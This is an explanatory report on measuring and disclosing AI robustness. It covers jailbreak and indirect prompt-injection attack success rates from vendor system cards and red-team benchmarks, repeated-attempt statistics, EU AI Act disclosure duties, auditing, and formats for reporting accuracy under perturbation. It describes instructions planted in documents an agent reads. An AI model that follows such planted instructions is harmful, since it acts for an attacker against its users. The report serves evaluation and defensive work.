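AILuminate also tests one message at a time, whereas a determined user can keep talking. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with longer conversations for 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it was almost 35 points lower in conversations for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points in either direction for eight of the 15 models, so a good result on single messages is weak evidence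 that a model will resist attacks in a longer conversation.

Another approach is to estimate what an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Cost is easier to interpret than a success rate because it suggests who could afford the attack, but the estimate can fall if someone finds a cheaper method.

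### Hostile instructions in the material an agent reads

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads. If a referral letter contains instructions from an attacker, the X-ray company's assistant should treat them as part of the letter's content and not follow them. Anyone who can get an agent to read a document can attempt this attack, and the same document can reach thousands of agents.

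The most detailed figures from late 2026 are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The security firm Gray Swan tested the model in 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that it had collected in public competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The corresponding rates for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

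Anthropic also reports tests in particular settings. In coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen), the attacker was a program optimised on the same scenarios used in the test. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, and then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Fable 5.1 working in | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
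|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The safeguards in the table inspect what the agent reads before it acts. In the browser test, a second check can also block dangerous actions. The same model's success rate therefore ranges from 0% to almost 57%, and a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

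The models' ranking also depends on which of the two coding attackers is used. Against the older one, Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 without safeguards, with attack success rates of 2.68% (when it reasoned before answering) and 9.26% respectively. Against the stronger one, the order reversed, with rates of 90.93% for Opus 5 and 56.87% for Fable 5.1. As with attacks on image classifiers, a low success rate may only show that the attacker was weak. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers seldom know the exact task or get 200 tries.

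Even in the tests with "safeguards off", Anthropic's product still passed some risky-looking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This protection against one kind of misuse apparently made the system more vulnerable to hostile content. These results don't establish that Fable 5.1 itself is immune, because the requests that reached it may have contained the weaker attacks.

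According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives average success rates for indirect prompt-injection attacks of 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct attacks on Sol, in which users try to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and don't measure a customer's chance of a breach. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same is true of prompt-injection tests.

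*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's methods. SecurityWeek reports that in one of its email scenarios, an attacker that kept refining its attempts succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. More recently, Anthropic's card reported an attack success rate of 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. This was the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

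OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.1% cannot be compared, because the attacks and tasks were different. Gray Swan's benchmark is a better basis for comparison, since all the models face attacks from the same collection, but the conditions still differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their specific protections against injection, while other companies' models may have had some switched on. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse.

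A model's robustness can also depend on how the hostile text arrives. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on the reported injection tests, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. A radiologist who copies a referral letter into the chat therefore faces a different risk from one whose agent opens the same letter. Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had already replaced Fable 5.1 by 11 November, when Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the next system card.

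### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. A patient attacker would therefore probably get through a system advertised as blocking 98% of attacks.

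Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder reports Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, which failed in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

One reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are safe and attacks on the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average success rate is 2%, but after 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one success is about 49%, not the 87% that the formula gives, because attacks on the safe half never succeed. When $p$ is an average over tasks, such variation always makes the formula overestimate the chance of a successful attack.

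In the Fable 5.1 card's results, successful attacks were unevenly spread across scenarios. With the older coding attacker, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 (with reasoning on and safeguards off). If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, about 18 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack in 200 attempts, but only seven did. On the same assumption, Fable 5.1's 9.26% success rate would have meant at least one successful attack in all 40 scenarios, but nine withstood all 200 attempts.

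If one attack fails, a lightly edited copy will probably fail too, so ten copies are less likely to succeed than ten different attacks. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts, but defenders also learn and may block a sender after the third suspicious message. Nobody can say in general which of these effects is largest, so testers should measure success after different numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single rate.

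Safeguards can look less effective when an attacker makes many attempts. In a February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, described by VentureBeat, attacks on the model while it used a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A hospital should ask for the success rate at the number of attempts a real attacker could plausibly make, which could be large for an agent that opens emails from strangers all day.

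### Singapore's tests

Singapore has gone further than most governments in turning a framework into tests that companies can run. Its 2022 toolkit, AI Verify, was built around principles that include robustness and was designed for traditional AI systems such as classifiers. In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models.

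AI Verify Foundation (2024) describes two ways to test a language model with the Moonshot toolkit. In benchmarking, Moonshot puts fixed questions to the model and scores the answers, and some of its benchmarks come from HELM. In red teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make the model misbehave. Companies can add their own questions, which is useful because general benchmarks often miss local knowledge. In the foundation's example, the model has to recognise that a statement about nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is false. According to Singapore Law Watch, the foundation agreed with MLCommons to develop a common benchmark for language models.

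In January 2026, IMDA (2026) published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit, voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The kit drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products, and on comments from more than 60 companies. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four risks: hallucination (making things up), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. None is called robustness, though vulnerability to adversarial prompts comes close. The list has no separate entry for consistency under rewording, so a company could test for all four risks without learning whether its assistant gives the same advice to two people who phrase a question differently.

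The kit tests the whole application, not just the model inside it. For the X-ray company, that would include the assistant's instructions, its filters and its access to patient records, all of which affect what an attacker can achieve. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the company connects its application to Moonshot, selects a risk and chooses how many prompts to run. For the data disclosure test, another language model judges the responses, and Moonshot converts the final score into a grade from A to E.

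This makes testing cheap enough for a small company, but to interpret the grade, a customer needs to know how many prompts the company used and which model judged the answers. If the assistant passes all 20 prompts in a short run, and those prompts are a random sample of the attacks it will face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 500 prompts and no failures, the limit would be about 0.6%, yet both runs could earn an A.

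## What are users told about robustness, and who checks it?

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers how robust those systems are, but it mostly leaves out end users such as patients. Until these duties apply, users depend on documents that companies publish voluntarily, and many of these lack the detail an outsider would need to check the results.

### What the instructions for use must contain

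Article 13 of the Act requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that deployers can understand. Article 13(3) requires these instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists no changes between Articles 11 and 17.

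The X-ray company's instructions would therefore have to mention its 92% accuracy and the lower accuracy it found in its own tests on grainy images and at a second hospital.

It is less clear whether the company would have to give figures for these conditions. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics they used, but it does not mention robustness. Article 13 also mentions metrics only for accuracy. The company might argue that a sentence such as "performance may decrease on noisy images" is enough. That seems a poor reading, since it is hard to state a level of anything without measuring it. But nobody can test the point in court until the duty applies.

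The duty to describe what affects robustness covers circumstances that are "known *and* foreseeable", whereas the next point in the list, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, covers those that are "known *or* foreseeable". The difference could matter because, read literally, the first wording lets a company avoid disclosing a weakness by not testing for it. A company that never tried a second hospital would not know about the drop, so it would not have to report it. Article 9 reduces this problem by requiring providers to test before sale, against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance, but Article 13 does not require them to tell deployers what those thresholds were.

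The deployer in this example is the hospital. Its radiologists should benefit too, because Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limitations. The instructions are not written for patients, and the Act does not oblige the hospital to share them. But providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must submit their instructions to an EU database that will be largely public, so a job applicant could read them there. The X-ray classifier would probably fall outside this rule, because it counts as high-risk through the law on medical devices.

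### What only the authorities see

Providers put the detailed evidence in the technical documentation, which they write for the authorities and for notified bodies, organisations that EU governments have approved to assess products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, includes Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain. The provider must describe its test data and procedures, name the metrics it used for robustness, explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and include test logs and signed, dated test reports.

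Annex IV also covers trade-offs between the Act's requirements. If the X-ray company had rejected a version that resisted attacks better but was less accurate on clean images, it would have to record the decision in the file. Radiologists might well want to know about it, but the Act gives the hospital no general right to see the file. The hospital can still ask for access in the purchase contract.

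A third document is the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states on its sole responsibility that the system complies with the Act. The provider also names any harmonised standards it used and any notified body involved. The declaration contains no test results, so a hospital that receives only this document learns that the provider considers the system robust enough, but not how robust it is.

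### Factsheets, model cards and system cards

Manufacturers in other industries have long issued similar written declarations that a product meets a standard. Arnold and colleagues modeled the factsheets they proposed at IBM in 2018 on these declarations. A factsheet is more informative than the EU declaration because the supplier has to answer questions about what it tested and what it found.

A model card, a format Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes what a trained model is for and how well it performs. It breaks down results by factors such as groups of people, the equipment that produced the input, and the surroundings. System cards, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI, are usually much longer and also cover the safeguards around a model.

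| Document | Where results on grain or a new hospital would go | Where results under attack would go |
|---|---|---|
| Factsheet | Safety, which includes performance on data unlike the training data | Security |
| Model card | Quantitative analyses, with the scanner or the hospital as a factor | No field of its own |
| System card | No fixed place | Usually the chapters on misuse and hostile content |

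The model card's factors suit the X-ray classifier well, since a scanner is the kind of equipment Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. But the developer chooses the factors, and a card that breaks results down only by age and sex would look complete without mentioning grain.

ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard from 2025, provides shared terms for the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system. A robustness result would presumably go with other performance information. The standard is a taxonomy, so it helps companies describe what they disclose but does not specify how much they should disclose.

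### What companies disclose in practice

Many model cards probably contain no robustness results, because developers often leave the evaluation and limitations sections, where such results would normally appear, blank. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those most often left blank.

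Large companies publish more, but their openness varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with one point for each item of information a company adequately disclosed. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

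The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. Some of the decline is real, since a few companies stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

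None of the 100 indicators is named after robustness. The 2025 edition merged the trustworthiness indicators from earlier editions into a group on risks, where companies can earn points for listing the risks they considered and publishing evaluations of them. Two other indicators cover the measures a company takes or recommends against adversarial attacks, but a company can describe these without saying how well they work. A developer that did not list robustness among its risks could apparently score very well without publishing any robustness figures. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that it is open about its models, but not that the models are robust.

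The index shows how hard it would be to check such figures. Companies often explained too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat an evaluation, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped, although overlap can inflate scores.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, similarly finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, a broad category that also includes fairness and privacy. Neither index counts how many companies publish a robustness figure, so the share could be higher or lower than these general findings suggest.

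### Who checks the claims under the AI Act

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, the Act lets the provider check its own work, under a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its technical documentation, decides whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation.

Products that already need an outside assessment under their own safety laws, as most diagnostic software does, go to a notified body. The notified body can demand more evidence or tests from the provider, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. The provider chooses the notified body, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Under the Act's own procedure, the provider must at least declare that it has not applied to another notified body at the same time.

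What an assessor examines matters as much as who the assessor is. Buscemi and colleagues divide checks into tests, which examine how a system behaves, and controls, which examine procedures and safeguards. Of their seven checks for robustness and safety, five are tests and two are controls. One control is to confirm that the system can hand over to a human when it fails. An assessor could confirm this from the X-ray company's documents without finding out whether a radiologist will be free to read the image. Even some of the tests, as worded, only require the assessor to establish that somebody has tried to attack the system or provoke a fault, so a provider that ran the attack and did badly would still pass.

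### What an auditor needs to know

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* distinguishes testing, which produces results, from auditing, which assesses whether those results support a particular claim. An auditor can make that judgement only if the claim specifies the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for success.

For the X-ray classifier, such a claim might be that the version now on sale loses no more than 8 points of accuracy when images contain the light grain used in the company's test. The measured drop was 6.0 points, with a confidence interval of 4.2 to 7.8, so the results support the claim. They do not support the shorter claim that the classifier is "robust to grain", because heavy grain lowers its accuracy by 13 points. An auditor would also want to know when the company chose the 8-point limit and whether the tested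 version is the one on sale.

The same paper sets out what a framework for these audits should cover. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them, such as defining the scope of the claim, checking the quality of the test data and documenting the limits of the conclusion. They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement and received 128 usable responses. Of the resulting 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were in agreement.

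That support is weaker than it looks. The researchers invited 1,720 people and only 8.3% replied. Of the respondents they kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Many of the requirements are also hard to disagree with, such as checking data quality, which got 87.5% agreement. Independent review, the requirement that bears most directly on who should do the checking, was among the less popular. It got 75.8% agreement, just above the 75% that the study required for "strongly supported", and a fifth of respondents were neutral about it.

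Two survey respondents pointed out a gap, which led to a 44th requirement, covering components from other companies. For instance, the X-ray company's report-writing assistant might run on a rented language model. An auditor might have no access to that model, and its owner could change it the day after the audit. Nobody rated this requirement because it was added after the survey. More importantly, the full set is a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet tried it in real audits to show whether it is useful.

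### How access limits the conclusion

An auditor with black-box access could check the claim about light grain by adding light grain to the company's X-rays and counting the errors. Checking the robust accuracy of 41% is harder, because the strongest attacks usually require access to the model's internals. A black-box auditor might find fewer harmful alterations and report a higher figure, with no way of knowing that it was too high.

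White-box access would help with the attacks but would not reveal how the company produced its own results. For that, the auditor needs what the paper calls outside-the-box access, which includes things like code, data and internal test reports. Without these, the auditor could not tell whether some of the 1,000 test images had also been in the training data, or whether the company had run the grain test five times and reported the best result. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor could not inspect and limit its conclusion accordingly.

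Under the AI Act, notified bodies get full access to the training and test data where relevant. They can examine the trained model only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking, and trade secret law still applies. This protects providers, but the access that matters most for attack tests comes last. A notified body can partly solve this problem by requiring the provider to run the attacks, if the body knows enough to judge whether they were strong.

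### Why results go out of date

An audit's conclusion can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. The company may update the model, or the hospital may replace its scanners or start treating older patients. Even if nothing about the system or the hospital changes, a researcher may publish a stronger attack than the one the audit used, and the classifier's robust accuracy may turn out to be well below 41%.

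*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including the discovery of new attacks. One respondent warned against reassessing after every minor change. That seems right, since a company that had to repeat the whole assessment after each small correction might put off making corrections. But it is hard to decide in advance which changes are minor, since even coarser rounding inside the model can matter.

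Under the Act, a provider must tell its notified body about any change to the system that could affect compliance. A hospital that buys new scanners has not changed the system, so the provider would not have to report the purchase. The provider's monitoring after sale might still detect the effect.

### The case against disclosure, and the replies

Some robustness results could help an attacker. If the X-ray company published the altered images that fooled its classifier, along with the program that made them, it would show anyone planning a false insurance claim how to alter an image. Publishing only the 41% figure would help an attacker much less. It suggests that tampering often works, but a fraudster would still have to find an alteration, and could learn as much by experimenting with a copy of the product. The hospital learns from the same figure not to rely on the classifier where someone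 has a motive to tamper.

However, the transparency index rewards companies for releasing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat an evaluation, and when the evaluation tests attacks, these may help attackers. Giving them to an auditor and publishing only the result is a reasonable compromise. Tests on grain or at a second hospital don't carry this risk, so security is a poor excuse for withholding their results.

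Companies also worry about trade secrets. A robustness figure reveals very little about how a product works, although a full description of the test data might identify the company's partners. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for firms that focus on business customers. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

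A more serious commercial objection is that candour can lose a company sales. Suppose one brochure gives 92% accuracy on clean images and 79% on grainy ones, and a rival's gives only the 92%. A hurried buyer may choose the rival, even if its product copes worse with grain. Wan and colleagues see similarly weak incentives among the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the index, perhaps because they want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The risk of losing sales is an argument for compulsory disclosure, since the rival would then have to publish its result on grainy images too. But this works only if both companies have to test for the same things, which the Act leaves to standards that do not exist yet.

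Much of what companies disclose goes unread, and reading it may not change what people do, as with the clinicians who followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays despite a warning. But instructions can help people who never read them. If the hospital's purchasing team sees that heavy grain lowers performance by 13 points, it can insist on better-maintained scanners for its radiologists.

Software can also do some of the reading. For six of the companies in the index, Wan and colleagues compared their own search for information with an AI agent's. On average, for 8 of the 100 indicators the agent missed something the researchers had found, and for 13 it found something they had missed. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers still had to check its findings.

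## How can robustness results be shown beside accuracy so that readers understand them?

Suppliers can make robustness results easier to understand by listing accuracy for each condition they tested, with the acceptance threshold beside it, and by counting mistakes as well as correct answers. Research on how people read medical statistics supports parts of this advice. There is less evidence from AI, because experiments have mostly tested single accuracy figures and certification labels.

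### A one-page report for the X-ray classifier

The X-ray company could fit its main results on one page. It would put the classifier's version and the test date at the top, since the results apply only to that version, and a table like this one below.

| Condition | Images | Correct (95% interval) | Drop in accuracy (95% interval) | Acceptance threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images from the same collection as the training data | 1,000 | 92% (±1.7) | – | At least 85% correct | Pass |
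| The same images with light grain | 1,000 | 86% (±2.2) | 6.0 points (4.2 to 7.8) | Drop below 8 points | Pass |
| Unaltered images from a second hospital | 1,000 | 79% (±2.5) | 13.0 points (10.0 to 16.0) | Drop below 8 points | Fail |
| The ordinary images after the worst change an attack could find, up to 2/255 per pixel | 1,000 | At most 41% (±3.0) | At least 51.0 points (±3.1) | At least 50% correct | Fail |

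Each row has its own verdict, with no overall verdict for the classifier. The ISO/IEC draft likewise requires testers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold. A pass in one row is weak evidence about the others because, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* points out, results under one type of change do not establish robustness to every other type.

Each drop needs its own interval. A reader who calculated one from the first two rows, as if they were unrelated samples, would wrongly conclude that the pass with light grain was in doubt.

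Readers could easily misread the interval in the last row, because it accounts only for chance variation in the company's choice of 1,000 images. A better attack could lower the accuracy further, so the row needs the words "at most". The fail would still stand, but a pass in this row would be provisional because a better attack could overturn it.

### Missed pneumonias and older patients

Accuracy counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as one mistake each. Suppose that 200 of the ordinary images show pneumonia, and 100 of those from the second hospital, where the disease is rarer. Suppose also that 300 of the ordinary images come from patients aged 70 or over, and 500 of the second hospital's. The company could then add these columns:

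| Condition | Pneumonias missed | False alarms | Correct, under 70 | Correct, 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 30 of 200 (15%) | 50 of 800 (6%) | 650 of 700 (93%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Light grain | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 800 (8%) | 630 of 700 (90%) | 230 of 300 (77%) |
| Second hospital | 20 of 100 (20%) | 190 of 900 (21%) | 415 of 500 (83%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

On these figures, light grain is more dangerous to patients than the change of hospital, although the classifier passed the grain test and failed the hospital test. With light grain, it misses 40% of pneumonias. At the second hospital, its errors are mostly false alarms, which waste time and worry people but seldom send a sick patient home. The company's 8-point threshold applies to accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these errors, so the company also needs a threshold for missed pneumonias.

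The age columns show which patients are most affected. With light grain, accuracy falls by about 3 points for younger patients and 13 for older ones, so the older group on its own would fail the 8-point test. The columns also help explain the result at the second hospital. If that hospital had the first collection's mix of ages, accuracy there would be 80.6% instead of 79%. The difference in ages therefore accounts for less than two of the 13 points lost there, and the company has to find other causes for the rest.

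Smaller groups give less certain figures. If 60 of the 200 pneumonia patients are 70 or over, a miss rate of 40% among them has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. A company that reports 20 groups will probably find one that looks unusually bad just by chance. It should choose the groups before the test, as it does the thresholds, and report the number of patients in each.

### Six points, 6.5% or 75%

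With light grain, the classifier makes 140 mistakes in 1,000 images instead of 80. The company can truthfully describe this in at least three ways:

- Accuracy falls by 6 percentage points (92 − 86).
- Accuracy falls by 6.5% (6 ÷ 92).
- Mistakes rise by 75% (60 ÷ 80).

For the attack, the same calculations give 51 points, 55% and 638%.

The drop in points suits auditors and engineers, whose thresholds are usually in points. The rise in mistakes is more useful to the people who have to deal with them. If correcting the classifier's errors on ordinary images takes a department eight hours a week, it should expect about 14 hours if all its images become lightly grainy. The 6.5% relative drop helps hardly anyone, because it is close enough to 6 points that readers will confuse the two, and no obvious decision depends on it.

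A 75% rise is only informative beside the starting number. A classifier that went from one mistake in 1,000 images to two would make 100% more mistakes and still be far better than the X-ray company's product. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example of the same problem in medicine. Breast screening sounds very effective when described as cutting deaths from breast cancer by 25%, and less so when described as one death fewer per 1,000 women. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, relative figures tend to magnify perceived risk and reduce understanding.

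Accuracy makes changes look small, whereas counting mistakes makes them look large. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports an experiment that asked general practitioners whether they would take a heart drug themselves. When the drug was said to cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 90 of 132 said yes. When it was said to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 25 of 136 did, although the effect is the same. The first question used a relative figure and described a lower risk, while the second used absolute figures and described a better chance, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. Accuracy resembles the second question because it gives the chance of a good outcome in absolute terms. Suppliers can therefore quote mistakes to make an improvement look large, or accuracy to make a loss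 look small.

Counts of cases, often called natural frequencies, are a good default. *Communicating study results to our patients* cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which only one of 24 physicians solved a clinical problem when given probabilities, but 16 of 24 did when given natural frequencies. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) also concluded that natural frequencies were probably the most suitable format, based on a randomised trial on decisions about statins, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*. For the classifier, that means writing "80 mistakes in 1,000 images, and 60 more with light grain". This gives both numbers without making readers work out what a percentage is a percentage of.

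### One score or several

A single score lets buyers rank products quickly. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) mentions a scorecard by Floridi and colleagues that rates an AI system on several dimensions and combines the ratings into an overall risk score.

The main fault of such scores is that they depend on the weights. With equal weights, the classifier's four accuracies average 74.5%. A rival that got 75% in every row would score higher, although it would make 250 mistakes in 1,000 ordinary images and the company's classifier would make only 80. If the company instead gave ordinary images 70% of the weight, and the other rows 15%, 10% and 5%, its classifier would score about 87% and the rival would still score 75%.

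Weighting each condition by how often it occurs seems fairer, but it can hide the problem altogether. If 10% of a hospital's images have light grain and the rest are ordinary, average accuracy is

$$0.9\times92\%+0.1\times86\%=91.4\%$$

Hardly anyone would investigate a fall of 0.6 points, and even the share of pneumonias missed would rise only from 15% to 17.5%. But the grainy images probably all come from one ageing scanner, where the classifier misses 40% of pneumonias. The average is the right figure for estimating how many mistakes the whole hospital will see, but not for deciding whether to replace the scanner.

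A profile reports accuracy and robustness as separate figures. IBM suggests factsheets for risk managers, regulators and the public that assess accuracy, robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability separately. The company's table is a profile of robustness alone. The main fault of a profile is that readers must weigh the figures themselves, and a busy reader may stop at the first row. Profiles also get long, because each kind and strength of perturbation needs its own row. A supplier can shorten a profile by printing the worst results and those for the most common conditions, and putting the rest in an appendix.

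### Curves, grades and warnings

A curve of accuracy against severity can replace some of those rows. The robustness curves that researchers proposed in 2026 are one example, and ISO/IEC's draft suggests collecting such results by adding noise of increasing strength. The classifier's curve would include the heavy-grain result that the table leaves out, an accuracy of 79%, which would fail the company's own threshold. A buyer could also see that accuracy falls below 84%, a drop of more than 8 points, somewhere between light and heavy grain.

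Curves are hard to use because the units on the horizontal axis mean little to a radiologist. The company could print a sample X-ray under each point so that a hospital can compare it with its own images. But some changes, such as moving from one hospital to another, can't be plotted on a curve because they have no scale of severity.

Letter grades are at the other extreme. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) tried out labels that show an AI model's predictive quality and resource use, modelled on the EU's energy labels. They interviewed 16 practitioners and compared the labels with other formats, including a research paper, a model card and an IBM factsheet. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, which one compared to shopping for a washing machine, but some misunderstood parts of the labels. The sample was small and came partly through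 the researchers' own networks, and five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers.

The main problem with grades is their boundaries. If B means 80% to 90% correct, the classifier gets a B with light grain and a C at the second hospital, where it is one point short. A product that scored 80% with light grain would also get a B, although it would make 60 more mistakes in 1,000 images than the company's classifier, which scored 86%. A single grade also has to be based on some condition, and a supplier would naturally prefer ordinary images. Fischer and colleagues recommend interactive labels that users can adapt to their needs, which would let a hospital see the figures behind the B.

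A system can warn the radiologist during use when it classifies an image as outside its intended domain. Similarly, the eye-disease model in the Thai field study rejected photographs taken in poor light. The main problem with warnings is false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unusual images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 1,000 images are unusual, it gives 90 correct warnings and 45 false ones. If only ten are unusual, it gives nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones, and radiologists will soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

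Users may also misjudge how far to trust a model in unusual cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data, even though it did worse on such data. *Warnings and Endorsements* proposes an explanation for why people correct an AI's predictions by much the same amount in ordinary and unusual cases, when they should correct more in the unusual ones. If a warning only reads "unusual image", the radiologist has to guess how much less to trust the answer. "Grainy image: the classifier misses about 40% of pneumonias like this" would be more useful, if the company has tested that level of grain.

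None of these formats is good enough alone. The profile seems the best basis because the company can derive the other formats from it, but nobody can recover a profile from a score or a grade.

### How a stated accuracy changes reliance

People act on accuracy figures. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people online and asked them to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then switch to it. Some saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been correct 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model.

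People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The stated accuracy still mattered after this feedback, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from 6.1% before.

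Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people saw in practice. In the first, with 757 new participants, people who had seen the model be right every time still relied on it more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. When the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected trust whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also affected trust, even after the model had performed poorly, perhaps because the two stated accuracies were further apart than before.

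The X-ray company's 92% would therefore probably have the most influence when a hospital first installs the classifier, before anyone there has seen it fail. Experience might correct the impression later, but the study's participants saw on a screen how accurate the model had been, information that radiologists usually lack. Yin and colleagues also found signs that people trusted the model more if it had beaten their own score, except when it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. If radiologists react in the same way, a hospital that expected 92% and got 79% might give up on a classifier that was still useful. However, the participants were laypeople guessing about romance for a bonus of ten cents per correct answer, so the study can't show how doctors would behave when a life depends on their decision.

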